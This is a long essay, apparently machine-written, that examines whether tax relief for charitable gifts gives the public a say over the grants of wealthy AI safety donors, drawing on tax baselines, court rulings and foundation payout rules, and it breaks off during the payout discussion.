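# The tax-subsidy argument for public accountability, applied to AI safety donors

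## The argument and the terms needed to test it

According to the tax-subsidy argument, the public deserves a say in how donors use their charitable gifts because governments reduce donors' taxes, which makes part of each gift public money. Critics of large American foundations have made this argument for decades. It is now relevant to a small group of very rich people who fund AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. If one of them gives hundreds of millions of dollars to that cause, which most voters would not rank first, and pays less tax as a result, do the tax breaks give those voters a say in the grants?

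The supposition that voters give AI low priority is safe. In the September 2026 round of Gallup's *Most Important Problem* survey, 1 percent of Americans named the advancement of computers and technology, the nearest category to AI, against 30 percent for government and poor leadership and 13 percent for the cost of living. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reported that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. But voters can rank AI low and still care about it. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described an AP-NORC survey that put living costs well ahead of AI, and a separate poll in which 72 percent opposed an AI data center in their community. Voters might well want a say, but that doesn't settle whether the tax code gives them a claim to one.

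### The argument, line by line

1. Tax relief for giving costs the treasury money.
2. That cost is a public contribution to the gift.
3. A public contribution creates a claim to a say in the use of the money.
4. This donor received the relief.
5. So the public has a claim to a say over this donor's grants.

Few writers state the argument this bluntly. Gara LaMarche, a former foundation president, comes close in Democracy Journal's *Democracy and the Donor Class*. He describes favorable tax treatment as a form of privatization because it puts money that elected government could have directed under private control. *How Public is Private Philanthropy*, a monograph by the lawyers Brody and Tyler (2022) for the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, is the main rebuttal. They deny that tax relief turns charitable assets into public money, and add that even if relief does count as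 a subsidy, most of the money still came from private sources.

The first question is whether tax relief is public money at all, because defenders of philanthropy usually dispute premise 2. The next is what a subsidy would entitle the public to, which tests premise 3. Testing premise 1 requires calculating the subsidy in a particular gift, which depends on what the donor would otherwise have done with the money. For example, the effect of a gift of shares on the treasury differs depending on whether the donor would have sold them this year or held them until death.

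Premise 4 is a factual claim about one donor. Testing it requires checking which vehicle the money went through, because gifts through companies and some advocacy groups earn no deduction, and then checking the donor's own tax position. If the subsidy turns out to be small or absent, the remaining question is which of the public's claims to accountability hold without it.

In this argument, a "say" can mean a public list of grants, a rule about how fast a foundation must spend, or control over who gets the money. In Boston Review's *Watchdogging Foundations*, LaMarche suggested community representation in foundation governance, which goes well beyond disclosure but falls well short of a public vote on each grant. The conclusion can claim only the kind of say that premise 3 supports, so showing that a subsidy justifies disclosure does not show that it justifies control.

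### Deduction and exemption

US law gives charity two main kinds of tax relief. The charitable deduction lets donors subtract gifts to qualifying charities from their taxable income. The tax exemption means that the charities themselves pay no tax on their income.

Rob Reich, the Stanford political theorist who gave the argument its modern form (not Robert Reich, the former labor secretary), explained the deduction with an example in Stanford News' *Stanford scholar addresses the problems with philanthropy*. Two people each give $1,000 to the same soup kitchen. The first pays tax at 40 percent. Deducting the gift lowers that donor's taxable income by $1,000 and tax bill by $400, so the gift costs the donor $600. The second pays tax at 20 percent and saves $200, so the same gift costs $800. If the saved tax is a public contribution, the public paid 40 cents of every dollar in the richer donor's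 gift and 20 cents of every dollar in the other's.

These are round numbers. The real figure for a large donor also depends on legal caps and on whether the gift is cash or appreciated stock, meaning shares worth more than the owner paid for them.

The exemption works more slowly. If a charity invests the $1,000 instead of spending it and earns $50 in the first year, it generally owes no tax on the $50, though a private foundation pays a small excise tax on investment income. An individual investor would owe tax on the same $50. The exemption on investment income matters little for a charity that spends gifts as they arrive, but it can matter a great deal for an endowment that lasts decades.

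A tax expenditure is revenue that a government gives up through a special tax rule. Economists and budget officials count it as if the government had spent it. Reich's *Philanthropy and its Uneasy Relation to Equality* argues that a dollar not collected has the same effect on the budget as a dollar paid out. In a later essay, Reich put the cost of tax subsidies for charitable giving in 2011 at $53.7 billion. That total covers charities nationwide, including churches, universities and food banks, so it doesn't show the size of the subsidy in any one donor's AI grants. It also isn't the full cost of tax relief for charities. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2020) leaves the exemption for charities' earnings out of its own projection of the subsidy.

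### The vehicles

Donors can route money in several ways, and the tax treatment differs with each.

- A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one donor or family. The donor deducts gifts to it and can sit on its board, but it must follow stricter rules on payout, disclosure and self-dealing than other charities.
- A public charity is a 501(c)(3) organization (the number is a section of the tax code) that is not a private foundation, usually because it has broad public support. The deduction is more generous here: according to the Congressional Research Service (2018), a donor can deduct cash gifts up to 60 percent of adjusted gross income, against 30 percent for gifts to most private foundations.
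- A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor takes the deduction on paying in and recommends grants later, sometimes years later.
- A philanthropic LLC is a limited liability company that a donor uses for giving, investing or advocacy. It is not a charity, and moving money into it earns no deduction.
- A 501(c)(4) organization is a tax-exempt social welfare group that may lobby freely. Donors cannot deduct gifts to it as charity.

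The last two also disclose less to the public. Reich has written that Mark Zuckerberg and other billionaires set up LLCs at least partly to avoid the transparency rules for foundations. In the AI safety field, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that one 501(c)(4) had taken $20 million from the AI company Anthropic, its only publicly disclosed donor, and at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors. This is awkward for the tax-subsidy argument, because the money the public knows least about may have received no deduction.

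### The donors

The best-known funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna launched in 2011. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away, and the organization is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Those sums cover global health and animal welfare as well as AI. TNW reported that one of its AI grants gave about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might deceive their users. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) also lists as funders Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, employees of the leading AI companies, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI.

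The newest money could far exceed the rest. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity and that the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares. Not all of that will go to AI safety, and donors get no deduction for a pledge until they transfer the shares. But the prospect of these gifts has already brought the tax-subsidy argument into Congress. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* noted that some members object to the revenue the treasury would lose when founders donate stock instead of selling it.

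### From Rockefeller to Reich

People were suspicious of foundations before the tax break existed. John D. Rockefeller's 1910 plan for a foundation met opposition in Congress, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's own history. Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, told a federal inquiry that the foundation was "inconsistent with our democratic aspirations." There was no charitable deduction at the time. Colinvaux (2020) dates it to the War Revenue Act of 1917, four years after the income tax. Congress added it because it worried that higher wartime taxes would reduce giving.

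Wright Patman, a Texas congressman who spent eight years investigating foundations, made their cost to the treasury a national issue in the 1960s. He argued that as great fortunes moved into tax-exempt foundations, "the cream is slipping out of our tax system" and ordinary families had to make up the difference. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation* describes how this complaint was received at the 1969 hearings on tax reform. The Treasury had just disclosed that 21 people with incomes above $1 million had paid no tax in 1967. John D. Rockefeller 3rd then testified, apparently expecting credit for it, that he had given enough to charity to owe nothing and had voluntarily paid the government between 5 and 10 percent. Committee members asked whether rich people should be able to opt out of taxes by funding the public benefits they preferred.

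The Treasury had already taken a narrower view than Patman's. *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* (2000) explains that the Treasury's 1965 report rejected the charge that foundations were dangerous concentrations of uncontrolled power. But the report accepted that the case for the deduction assumes public benefits will make up for the lost revenue, and that this assumption weakens if a foundation can hold the gift and its earnings indefinitely. To address this, it proposed a minimum annual payout, which Congress adopted in 1969 along with a ban on self-dealing. The first official use of the subsidy argument therefore led to a rule about when foundations must spend and left the choice of cause to the donor.

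According to Inside Philanthropy's *"Impossible to Justify." A Political Scientist Takes on American Philanthropy* (2019), Reich became interested in the subject after his family received a letter asking for $2,000 for the public schools of Palo Alto, one of the richest towns in California. He wondered why the federal government was subsidizing such gifts. The 2013 Boston Review essay "What Are Foundations For?" retells a story about the financier George Soros from Mark Dowie's book *American Foundations*. During a dispute over grants, Soros supposedly said that it was his money and the foundation would do things his way. A junior employee replied that about half of it would have been in the Treasury if Soros hadn't put it in the foundation. The story is secondhand and the "about half" figure is unchecked, but the reply illustrates the argument that tax subsidies give the public a claim to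 hold donors accountable.

Reich developed the case in the 2018 book *Just Giving*, whose conclusions are milder than line 5 might suggest. Reich wants foundations to answer to democratic purposes but also defends their freedom to fund unpopular and long-term work. A critic who wants voters to steer a particular donor's AI grants goes further than Reich does.

### A different complaint: power

Critics often also complain that large donors have too much power over public life, whatever their tax treatment. Reich separates this complaint from the tax argument. Summarizing the book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Reich proposes replacing the deduction with a flat, capped credit worth the same to every donor, but concedes that Bill Gates would still have far more effect on society than Reich would. Larry Kramer, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, went further in Boston Review's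 *Money, Power, and Constraint*, arguing that Reich's real worry is wealth. Rich individuals who spend their own money on politics face fewer disclosure duties than foundations do, and they also get tax breaks, such as low rates on capital gains.

The complaint about power and the tax-subsidy argument can apply to different gifts. Suppose two people each give $50 million to the same AI safety group. One deducts the gift from US taxes, while the other lives abroad, owes no US tax and gets no US relief. The gifts buy the same influence, so the complaint about power applies equally to both, but the tax-subsidy argument applies only to the first. The tax-subsidy argument also covers the person who gave $1,000 to the soup kitchen and saved $200, though nobody fears that donor's power. Someone who objects to both $50 million gifts but not to the $1,000 one may think $200 is too little to matter.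 More likely, they object to the donors' power, and proof that a donor never took a deduction would not answer that objection.

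## Deciding whether tax relief for giving is public money

Premises 1 and 2 need different evidence. Premise 1 says that the treasury would have collected more from this donor without the relief. Premise 2 adds that the missing revenue is the public's contribution to the gift. To defend premise 2, a critic has to say how much tax the donor properly owed. The relief looks like a contribution if the donor owed tax on the money and Congress waived it, but if money that people give away should never have been taxed, Congress waived nothing. Tax scholars call the standard for what someone properly owes a baseline, and premise 2 depends on which baseline is right.

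### Surrey's baseline: all income

Critics take their baseline from Stanley Surrey, a law professor who ran tax policy at the Treasury in the 1960s. According to Kleinbard's *A Reconsideration of Tax Expenditure Analysis*, Surrey introduced the phrase "tax expenditures" in 1967 for special tax rules that deliberately depart from the accepted idea of net income.

Griffith (1989) explains Surrey's method in *Theories of Personal Deductions in the Income Tax*. Surrey divided the income tax into a structural part, which includes the tax rates, personal exemptions and accounting period, and special preferences, which favor some activity or group. He then treated anyone who used a preference as having paid the full normal tax and received a government check for the difference.

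Surrey needed a definition of income to work out the "normal tax," and he adapted one from the economists Robert Haig and Henry Simons. They defined income as everything a person consumes during a period plus any change in the person's wealth, minus only the costs of earning that income. Under this definition, someone who earns $100 and gives it to charity still has $100 of income, because they spent it on something they chose, much like someone who buys a $100 coat. If the donor pays no tax on that $100, Surrey's method counts the uncollected tax as a subsidy.

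US budget officials adopted the method. The Treasury drew up its first tax expenditure budget for fiscal year 1968, and in 1974 Congress required the president to report tax expenditures every year. The official list includes the charitable deduction. Sugin (2016), in *Rhetoric and Reality in the Tax Law of Charity*, added up the entries for the deduction and got a cost of $745 billion over the ten years starting in 2015.

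The listing is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it looks. Griffith points out that Surrey did not apply the Haig-Simons definition strictly. He left unrealized gains (growth in the value of unsold assets) out of the normal tax base because people generally accepted that the income tax didn't cover these gains. But the charitable deduction is just as old and familiar, and Griffith finds no clear reason to defer to custom in one case and not the other.

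Officials have doubted the baseline too. In the early 1980s the Reagan Treasury gave up on an ideal baseline, stating that "there is no common agreement" on what it should be, though it later resumed publishing figures on Surrey's baseline alongside its own. By 2008 the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation had concluded that tax expenditure analysis no longer gave policymakers credible insights, because not everyone accepted the "normal" tax on which it relied. A critic who cites the official list therefore still has to defend Surrey's assumption.

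### Andrews's baseline: what the donor consumes or keeps

"Personal Deductions in an Ideal Income Tax," a 1972 article by another law professor, William Andrews, offers the main alternative. Andrews agreed with Surrey that an ideal tax base exists and that departures from it are like government spending, but he thought the ideal base was personal consumption and accumulation. In Griffith's account, Andrews counted as consumption only private goods and services that one household uses up, so that others can't enjoy them. On this view, a donor who gives away $100 has neither consumed the money nor kept it, so it doesn't belong in the donor's taxable income, and the deduction takes it out.

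Andrews supported this with a comparison. A doctor spends every Friday treating homeless patients at a free clinic. A tax lawyer, whose skills are no use to those patients, spends every Friday working for paying clients and gives the day's fees to the poor. The doctor owes no tax on the value of the unpaid work, but without a deduction the lawyer would owe tax on the fees, despite making much the same sacrifice.

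Suppose someone who pays tax at 40 percent earns $100 and gives all of it to a charity, and that the whole gift is deductible.

| | Surrey's baseline | Andrews's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Income that the tax should reach | $100 | $0 |
| Tax properly owed | $40 | $0 |
| Tax paid | $0 | $0 |
| Public contribution | $40 | $0 |
| Donor's own contribution | $60 | $100 |

Both columns describe the same events, which leave the charity with $100 and the treasury and the donor with nothing. The disagreement is about what the donor should have owed, so examining the accounts more closely can't settle which column is right.

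Surrey's column looks more natural if the same money is delivered differently. The donor could pay $40 in tax and give the remaining $60, and the government could then send the charity $40. The charity would still get $100, and few people would deny that the government had paid part of it. Sugin proposes replacing the deduction with a matching grant of this kind and notes that Britain already uses one. Andrews could answer that the government should never have collected the $40 it passes on. The comparison shows that a deduction and a grant can have the same financial effect on everyone, but it doesn't show how much tax the donor owed.

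The better objections to Andrews concern the meaning of consumption. Simons defined it as "the exercise of control over the use of society's scarce resources," and rejected a deduction for gifts. A donor who sends $100 million to AI safety research exercises a great deal of control by deciding what dozens of skilled people will work on. Griffith adds the counterexample of a doctor who treats the manager of a cable company and receives a free movie channel in return. Watching it takes nothing away from other subscribers, yet few people would say that the doctor should get it tax-free. So something shouldn't escape tax just because others can still enjoy it. Some donors also get something for themselves, such as the opera subscriber who sees their name on the list of benefactors.

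Griffith's larger complaint is that neither Surrey nor Andrews ties his preferred tax base to a coherent principle about how people should share the tax burden. *The Charitable Contributions Deduction*, a paper from the Tax Policy Center, suggests that the technical debate about income may hide a disagreement about charity and government. That fits AI safety, where people who want elected officials to decide how much the country spends on AI risk will tend to see the $40 as diverted revenue, while people who want funders that don't answer to the government will tend to see it as money the government had no reason to take.

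Andrews's defense also has a gap that matters for these donors, because much of their wealth is in shares. Suppose a donor earns a $1,000 salary and gives a public charity shares worth $100 that were bought years ago for almost nothing. US law generally lets the donor deduct the full $100, even though the donor never paid tax on the gain. (The gift is well under the usual limit for such deductions, 30 percent of a year's income.) The deduction lowers the donor's taxable salary to $900. But the donor gave away none of the salary, and Andrews's baseline would tax all $1,000. At a 40 percent tax rate, the donor receives $40 of relief that Andrews's argument doesn't justify. Sugin, who supports tax benefits for charity, calls this treatment of appreciated property "outrageously generous." For a gift of highly appreciated stock, there is a subsidy under both baselines, though its size depends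 on the donor's alternatives.

### From lost revenue to a contribution

Even on Surrey's baseline, the lost revenue doesn't necessarily reach the charity. The donor claims the deduction, so the charity receives the tax saving only if the donor gives more because of it. Sugin argues that the deduction subsidizes charities only when it leads donors to raise their gifts by at least as much as they save. Otherwise it is a windfall for donors.

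Suppose a donor would have given an AI safety group $100 whether or not the gift was deductible. The deduction costs the treasury $40, so premise 1 is true. But the group receives $100 either way, and the donor keeps the $40. Premise 2 is then false as worded, because the public has contributed to the donor and added nothing to the grant. A critic could fairly object to the windfall, but that would be a reason to take back the $40 or end the deduction rather than to let the public choose the grant.

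This problem is worst for the most committed donors. Someone who signed a pledge to give away most of a fortune may not respond much to the tax rate. The economic studies that Sugin cites conflict on how much the deduction encourages giving in general, and a national average wouldn't show how one billionaire responds.

### The charity's own exemption

Official budgets list the charitable deduction as a tax expenditure but leave out charities' tax exemption. Brody and Tyler say the Joint Committee on Taxation regards the exemption as part of the proper tax base. Sugin suggests that it may be left out because it is hard to work out what a charity would otherwise owe.

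Boris Bittker and George Rahdert developed that point in a 1976 *Yale Law Journal* article. They argued that the exemption is not a hidden subsidy, because the rules for measuring a business's profit don't fit an organization that isn't trying to make one. For example, a charity that receives $1 million in gifts and spends it all on researchers' salaries has no profit to tax if the salaries count as costs, as they would for a business, and nothing to tax if the gifts don't count as income. Sugin cites the article for the possibility that the exemption has no economic value.

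That conclusion is plausible for a group that spends what it receives, but much less so for a foundation with a large endowment, whose dividends, interest and gains are easy to measure. Even Brody and Tyler accept that the exemption is best understood as covering investment income. So a critic who relies on the exemption has a better case against a donor's endowed foundation than against the research groups it funds.

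### Whose money was it before tax?

Defenders of donors often support Andrews's conclusion with the simpler argument that the money was the donor's to begin with. On this view, the government doesn't give people anything when it declines to take what they own.

The philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel attack that thought in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). They argue that pre-tax income has no moral standing of its own. People earn it through markets, contracts and companies that depend on a tax-funded legal system. Without taxes, nobody could have earned their pre-tax income, so it can't be what they owned before the state stepped in. In Murphy and Nagel's view, people are entitled to whatever a fair system of taxes and public spending leaves them. Sugin notes that they coined the term "everyday libertarianism" for the common belief that people start out owning all their pre-tax income.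 The philosopher Robert Nozick defended an uncompromising version of that belief and likened taxing earnings to forced labor.

If Murphy and Nagel are right, a donor can't refute premise 2 by pointing to a pay slip, because how much of the $100 belonged to the donor depends on the tax rules, and the two sides disagree about those rules.

But if the public has a claim on a gift because society helped to produce the donor's income, it has the same claim on income that people spend on houses, start-ups and yachts. All private money would then be partly public, whether or not it was deducted or given to charity. This is a problem for the critic, because the tax-subsidy argument would become a general argument about wealth that no longer depended on the donor's tax relief.

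Murphy and Nagel's claim also weakens the argument that the forgone tax belongs to the Treasury. If no one owns pre-tax income apart from the rules, then the government doesn't own a share of it apart from the rules either. The rule Congress wrote lets the donor choose between keeping $60 and directing $100 to charity. Under that rule, a donor who gives never owed the $40. The employee in the Soros story who said it "would have been in the Treasury" was describing what would have happened if the donor had chosen differently. Murphy and Nagel's view therefore helps a critic who wants to change the deduction for future gifts much more than one who wants a say over gifts already made under existing law.

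### What the courts have decided

Judges have faced narrower questions that don't require choosing between Surrey and Andrews, such as whether tax relief counts as government support under a particular clause of the Constitution or a particular statute. Their answers vary with the question.

**Walz v. Tax Commission (1970).** The Supreme Court upheld New York's property tax exemption for churches, which was part of a broader exemption for nonprofit groups, against the charge that it unlawfully supported religion. In a separate opinion, writing only for himself, Justice William Brennan said that a subsidy transfers public money to an organization, while an exemption "involves no such transfer." Defenders of donors like to quote this passage, but the case concerned local property tax, and the Court did not decide whether an income tax deduction is a subsidy.

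*Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983) is the best authority for premise 2. A group that wanted to lobby sought 501(c)(3) status, which would have let its donors deduct their gifts. The Supreme Court upheld the limit on lobbying by such charities. It described exemption and deductibility as subsidies delivered through the tax system, and said that Congress had "simply chosen not to pay for" the group's lobbying. But the Court added that tax breaks and cash subsidies are not "in all respects identical," and it relied partly on the group's ability to lobby through a separate 501(c)(4) organization. The decision let Congress refuse to subsidize an activity, but it did not give the public a voice in choosing among the activities that Congress does subsidize.

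In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the IRS could deny tax exemption to a university with racially discriminatory policies, because a charity may not violate clearly established public policy. In language close to the tax-subsidy argument's, the Court wrote that when the government exempts an organization, other taxpayers become "indirect and vicarious 'donors.'" But the ruling gave those taxpayers no power over the university's budget. It also did not require charities to share the majority's priorities, so a charity doesn't violate public policy by working on a risk most voters rank low. Justice Lewis Powell wrote separately to stress that exemptions support a diversity of groups and viewpoints.

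In *Arizona Christian School Tuition Organization v. Winn* (2011), the Supreme Court considered an Arizona tax credit for donations to groups that fund private school scholarships, some of them at religious schools. The credit was worth a dollar for each dollar given, so donations within its limits cost the taxpayer nothing. Sugin points out that the case for calling tax relief a public subsidy could hardly be stronger. Yet the Court ruled by five votes to four that other taxpayers had no standing to sue. The majority reasoned that contributors "spend their own money, not money the State has collected." Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, called the distinction between tax credits and appropriations one "in search of a difference."

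Sugin reads the majority opinion as a rejection of tax expenditure analysis as a legal framework, but the ruling was about who may sue. The Court did not decide whether the credit was constitutional, and it left the 1983 decisions in place. Congress can still treat tax relief as a subsidy when it sets the conditions for charitable status, even though an individual taxpayer generally can't sue on the theory that someone else's tax break is public spending.

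**Buettner-Hartsoe v. Baltimore Lutheran High School Association (2024).** The most recent of the five cases concerned whether tax relief counts as federal funding. A former student and her mother sued a Lutheran school in Maryland over alleged sexual harassment. They sued under Title IX, which bans sex discrimination only in education programs "receiving Federal financial assistance." They argued that the school's 501(c)(3) status counted as such assistance, and the trial court agreed.

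The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. Writing for a unanimous panel in *Buettner-Hartsoe v. Baltimore Lutheran High School Association*, Thacker (2024) read the statute as requiring a transfer of funds. A tax exemption lets an organization keep its money, so "no funds actually change hands." The student's side also argued that the school benefited from the deduction for donors. A donor taxed at 20 percent must earn $125 to give $100 after tax, but only $100 if the gift is deductible, and in their view the school shared in the $25 difference. Thacker answered that the donors receive no federal funds either, and that any benefit to the school from larger gifts was too indirect to count.

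The ruling interprets one phrase in a statute, and Thacker accepted that exempt status is a benefit. The panel expressly left open whether the IRS could make schools follow Title IX as a condition of exemption. According to Faegre Drinker's *Fourth Circuit's Buettner-Hartsoe Ruling and Its Potential Effect on Race-Conscious Criteria*, the ruling does not bind parties outside the Fourth Circuit, and the Supreme Court could still take up the question. Courts have long disagreed. Clark Hill's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Contours of Laws Applicable to Tax-Exempt Entities* contrasts a 1972 decision, which held that the parallel law on race covers tax assistance, with a 2001 decision, which held that exempt status alone does not trigger Title IX.

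Bart (2025), in *Exempt but Not Immune*, argued that the Fourth Circuit was wrong to hold that tax exemption is not "federal financial assistance" under Title IX. Bart reasoned that exempt schools save money at the expense of federal revenue and that the Supreme Court has told judges to read Title IX broadly. In December 2025 Bart still called the question open. If Bart's view prevailed, charities of every kind would be subject to rules against discrimination, since federal laws on race, disability and age use the same phrase, but the public would not get a vote on their grants.

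### The three "myths" and the replies

Brody and Tyler use the legal record to attack what they call myths about public money. The Philanthropy Roundtable, whose members are donors, suggested and funded their monograph, with support from the Searle Freedom Trust. The Roundtable says it placed no restrictions on the content. The work is still best read as advocacy for one side, though its account of the law mostly holds up independently of that advocacy.

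*Respecting Foundation and Charity Autonomy* (Brody and Tyler 2010), a law review version, sets out the three claims again. One is that charities are public because they must serve public purposes and answer to state attorneys general. Brody and Tyler reply that the state supervises charities to make sure the money goes to charitable purposes, but donors and boards still choose which ones. In 2008 Missouri's governor, Matt Blunt, tried to make a private health foundation spend 80 percent of its grant budget on state health programs, on the ground that its assets arguably "rightly belong to Missouri taxpayers." Brody and Tyler regard this as the kind of confusion that the phrase "public money" encourages.

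Courts have almost always rejected another claim, that charities are arms of the state because states charter them. The notable exception is *Jackson v. Statler Foundation* (1974), in which a man accused 13 foundations in western New York of racial discrimination. A federal appeals panel let the case go forward, partly because it saw tax-exempt status as a mark of government approval, but it limited its reasoning to claims of racial discrimination. Judge Henry Friendly objected that a widely available tax exemption is "the least possible form of government support" apart from services like police and fire protection. Later courts have mostly followed Friendly's view.

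Brody and Tyler's most effective reply to the tax-subsidy argument is a comparison with other tax breaks. Homeowners who deduct mortgage interest still choose their own furniture, and companies that take a credit for research keep control of their laboratories. Even direct government payments don't turn private assets into public ones. Boeing's assets remain private although the Defense Department is a major customer. This is a good argument against public ownership or general control, but it doesn't show that the tax breaks aren't subsidies, and many people would call the mortgage deduction one. Brody and Tyler say it isn't clear whether tax relief for charity is best described as a subsidy, as part of the definition of income, or as a mixture of both.

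Their fallback, that most of the money is private even if the relief is a subsidy, depends on a calculation that can give a different result for gifts of appreciated stock. Their point about donors' rights is stronger. Suppose the public supplied 35 percent of a gift. A private donor who supplied 35 percent could attach conditions when giving the money, but wouldn't get a shareholder's vote on how the charity is run. It's hard to see why the public should get more for its 35 percent.

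The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, which presses foundations to be more accountable, replied soon after the monograph first appeared, in its *NCRP Statement Regarding the Philanthropy Roundtable's "How Public is Private Philanthropy"* (2009). It argued that Brody and Tyler had asked the wrong question. Other taxpayers have to make up the revenue lost to foundations' tax breaks, it said, so they have a stake in how well foundations perform, whoever owns the assets. The committee therefore calls foundation money partly public and partly private.

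The reply is right that people can have a legitimate interest in an institution without owning it. But the committee also compares taxpayers to investors, citing the government's rescue of banks and carmakers. That comparison is weak because the government bought shares and made loans on stated terms in those rescues, while a taxpayer whose bill is slightly higher because someone else made a deductible gift has no such agreement. The committee's other question, whether the benefits of philanthropy justify the cost of the tax breaks, is a fair one for deciding whether Congress should keep the deduction. A voter can ask it without claiming any right over a particular foundation's grants.

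Sugin agrees with Brody and Tyler that charity is private in practice. Donors choose how much to give and to whom, boards choose the projects, and tax law includes no test of how well a charity serves the public. But Sugin thinks describing charity as serving a public purpose is harmful, because it encourages people to expect charities to do the government's job and to regard taxes as optional for the generous. Sugin would instead tax people properly, fund public duties through the government, and stop pretending that charity is public. Tax benefits would then be justified by charity's contribution to pluralism, meaning its ability to support ideas that a majority wouldn't fund. A defender of AI safety donors could use this argument to justify the subsidy without denying that it exists. But the argument works as Sugin intends only if the government first meets its own responsibilities.

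### A version of premise 2 that holds up

Someone testing the tax-subsidy argument can reasonably call the relief a subsidy. The Supreme Court has done so, US budget officials do so, and even Andrews's baseline does not justify all of the relief for gifts of appreciated stock. For a cash gift, anyone who calls the relief a subsidy should say that the claim assumes a tax on all income, because a defender can reject that assumption without getting any facts wrong. They should also have some reason to think that the relief made the gift larger.

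None of this makes a foundation's assets government property. No court in the five cases above held that it did, and governments routinely subsidize things they don't own, such as home mortgages and corporate research. A critic who wants a say over the grants has to rely on premise 3 and show that this kind of subsidy carries such a right.

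## What a subsidy entitles the public to

If the critic is right that a donor's tax relief is a subsidy, whether it entitles the public to a say in the grants (premise 3) still depends on the kind of say. Few people would object to a law that lets taxpayers read a list of a foundation's grants, but many would object to one that lets them vote on each grant. The table lists the kinds of say from weakest to strongest and shows what federal law already requires of private foundations.

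| Kind of say | What the public gets | Current rule for private foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A record of who received money and how much | An annual return that anyone can read |
| Limits on purpose | A boundary around what counts as charity | Charitable purposes only, no election campaigning, almost no lobbying |
| Payout and self-dealing rules | Some assurance that the money reaches charities and not insiders | Yearly payout of about 5 percent of investment assets, and a ban on most deals with insiders |
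| Public seats on boards | Votes for outsiders on the foundation's decisions | None |
| Control over grants | The choice of recipients | None |

Congress created the core of these rules in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, though it has changed some of the numbers since.

### Disclosure

A subsidy makes a good case for disclosure. Taxpayers who help pay for a grant need to know what it bought, if only to decide whether Congress should continue the subsidy. The size of the subsidy hardly matters here, because even if it covers only 40 percent of a grant, there is no sensible way to disclose just that share.

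A private foundation's annual return, Form 990-PF, lists its grants, investments, officers' pay and large contributors, so a voter can look up which AI safety groups it supported, often with a delay of a year or so. The voter can't trace a donor-advised fund's grants to a donor, because the charity that holds the account reports its grants but doesn't have to reveal which donor recommended them, even though that donor's deduction is at least as generous as a foundation donor's.

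In July 2026, the House Ways and Means Committee passed a bill that would make tax-exempt organizations report foreign donations to the IRS (Mizell, 2026, *House committee passes Foreign Funding Transparency Act to expose foreign donations*). A donor who lives abroad and owes no US tax gets no US deduction, so the deduction can't justify this requirement. The bill's supporters cite concerns about foreign influence, which they would have even if there were no tax break.

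Disclosure has a drawback, too. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, Reich warned that a foundation that cares about its reputation will be less willing to risk failure. Publishing a list of recipients and amounts probably does little harm of this kind. Requiring foundations to publish their internal arguments about each grant could do much more, and it's hard to see why a subsidy would require it.

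### Limits on purpose

Congress subsidizes charity because charity is supposed to benefit the public, so it can insist that the money go to charity. If a donor deducted $1 million and the foundation spent it on the donor's beach house, the public would lose tax revenue and get nothing in return. The legal definition of charity is broad, and AI safety research easily fits under science or education.

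The restriction on lobbying follows fairly directly from the subsidy, because Congress can decline to pay for lobbying, as the Supreme Court held in 1983. But Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, notes in Boston Review's *Policy Advocates* that the charities foundations fund face less strict rules. A foundation that can't lobby for an AI bill can still give general support to a public charity that does some lobbying.

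A rule that reserved tax relief for causes that most voters rank highly would go much further. The deduction would then mostly duplicate what elected governments already do. Officials would also have to apply the rule, and their views change with elections. In the Bob Jones case, the IRS denied tax exemption to a university with racially discriminatory policies. Shaw (2026), in *Officials, law firms, oppose proposed private school exemption rules*, describes a proposal to deny exemption to private schools with race-based policies, including those meant to promote diversity. House Democrats, state attorneys general and law firms have asked the Treasury and the IRS to withdraw or narrow it.

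If officials could judge whether AI safety deserves its tax relief, that power would also pass to administrations that supporters of the idea dislike. Some senators seem to share this concern. The NonProfit Times' *U.S. Senate Passes Bill With NPO Protection Provisions* reported that the Senate unanimously passed a bill on September 30, 2026, with amendments meant to protect groups that seek or hold nonprofit status, though the bill's prospects were doubtful.

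### Payout and self-dealing

The ban on self-dealing stops donors from using subsidized gifts for their own benefit. It covers most sales, loans and leases between a foundation and its insiders, even when the terms are fair. For example, a donor can't deduct a $10 million gift to a foundation and then have the foundation lend the money to the donor's start-up. Any argument for subsidizing charity would support a rule like this.

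A private foundation must distribute about 5 percent of its investment assets each year, and reasonable administrative costs count toward the total. This payout rule addresses the Treasury's 1965 concern that a foundation could indefinitely hold a gift the donor had already deducted, along with the gift's earnings.

Foundations can pay out the 5 percent minimum and still grow. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026), in *Gilded Giving 2026*, a report for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, cite an average foundation return of 7.2 percent a year over five years. At that rate, a foundation with $1 billion that distributes $50 million ends the year $22 million richer. Collins and colleagues found a median payout of 5.1 percent in 2024 among the 144 private foundations with more than $1 billion, and concluded that most treat the minimum as a maximum. If the foundations below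 10 percent had paid out 10 percent that year, charities would have received another $23.4 billion. According to Pollard (2026), in *Marguerite Casey Foundation plans to give at least $50M annually*, foundations usually reply that a higher payout would risk reducing how long they can operate.

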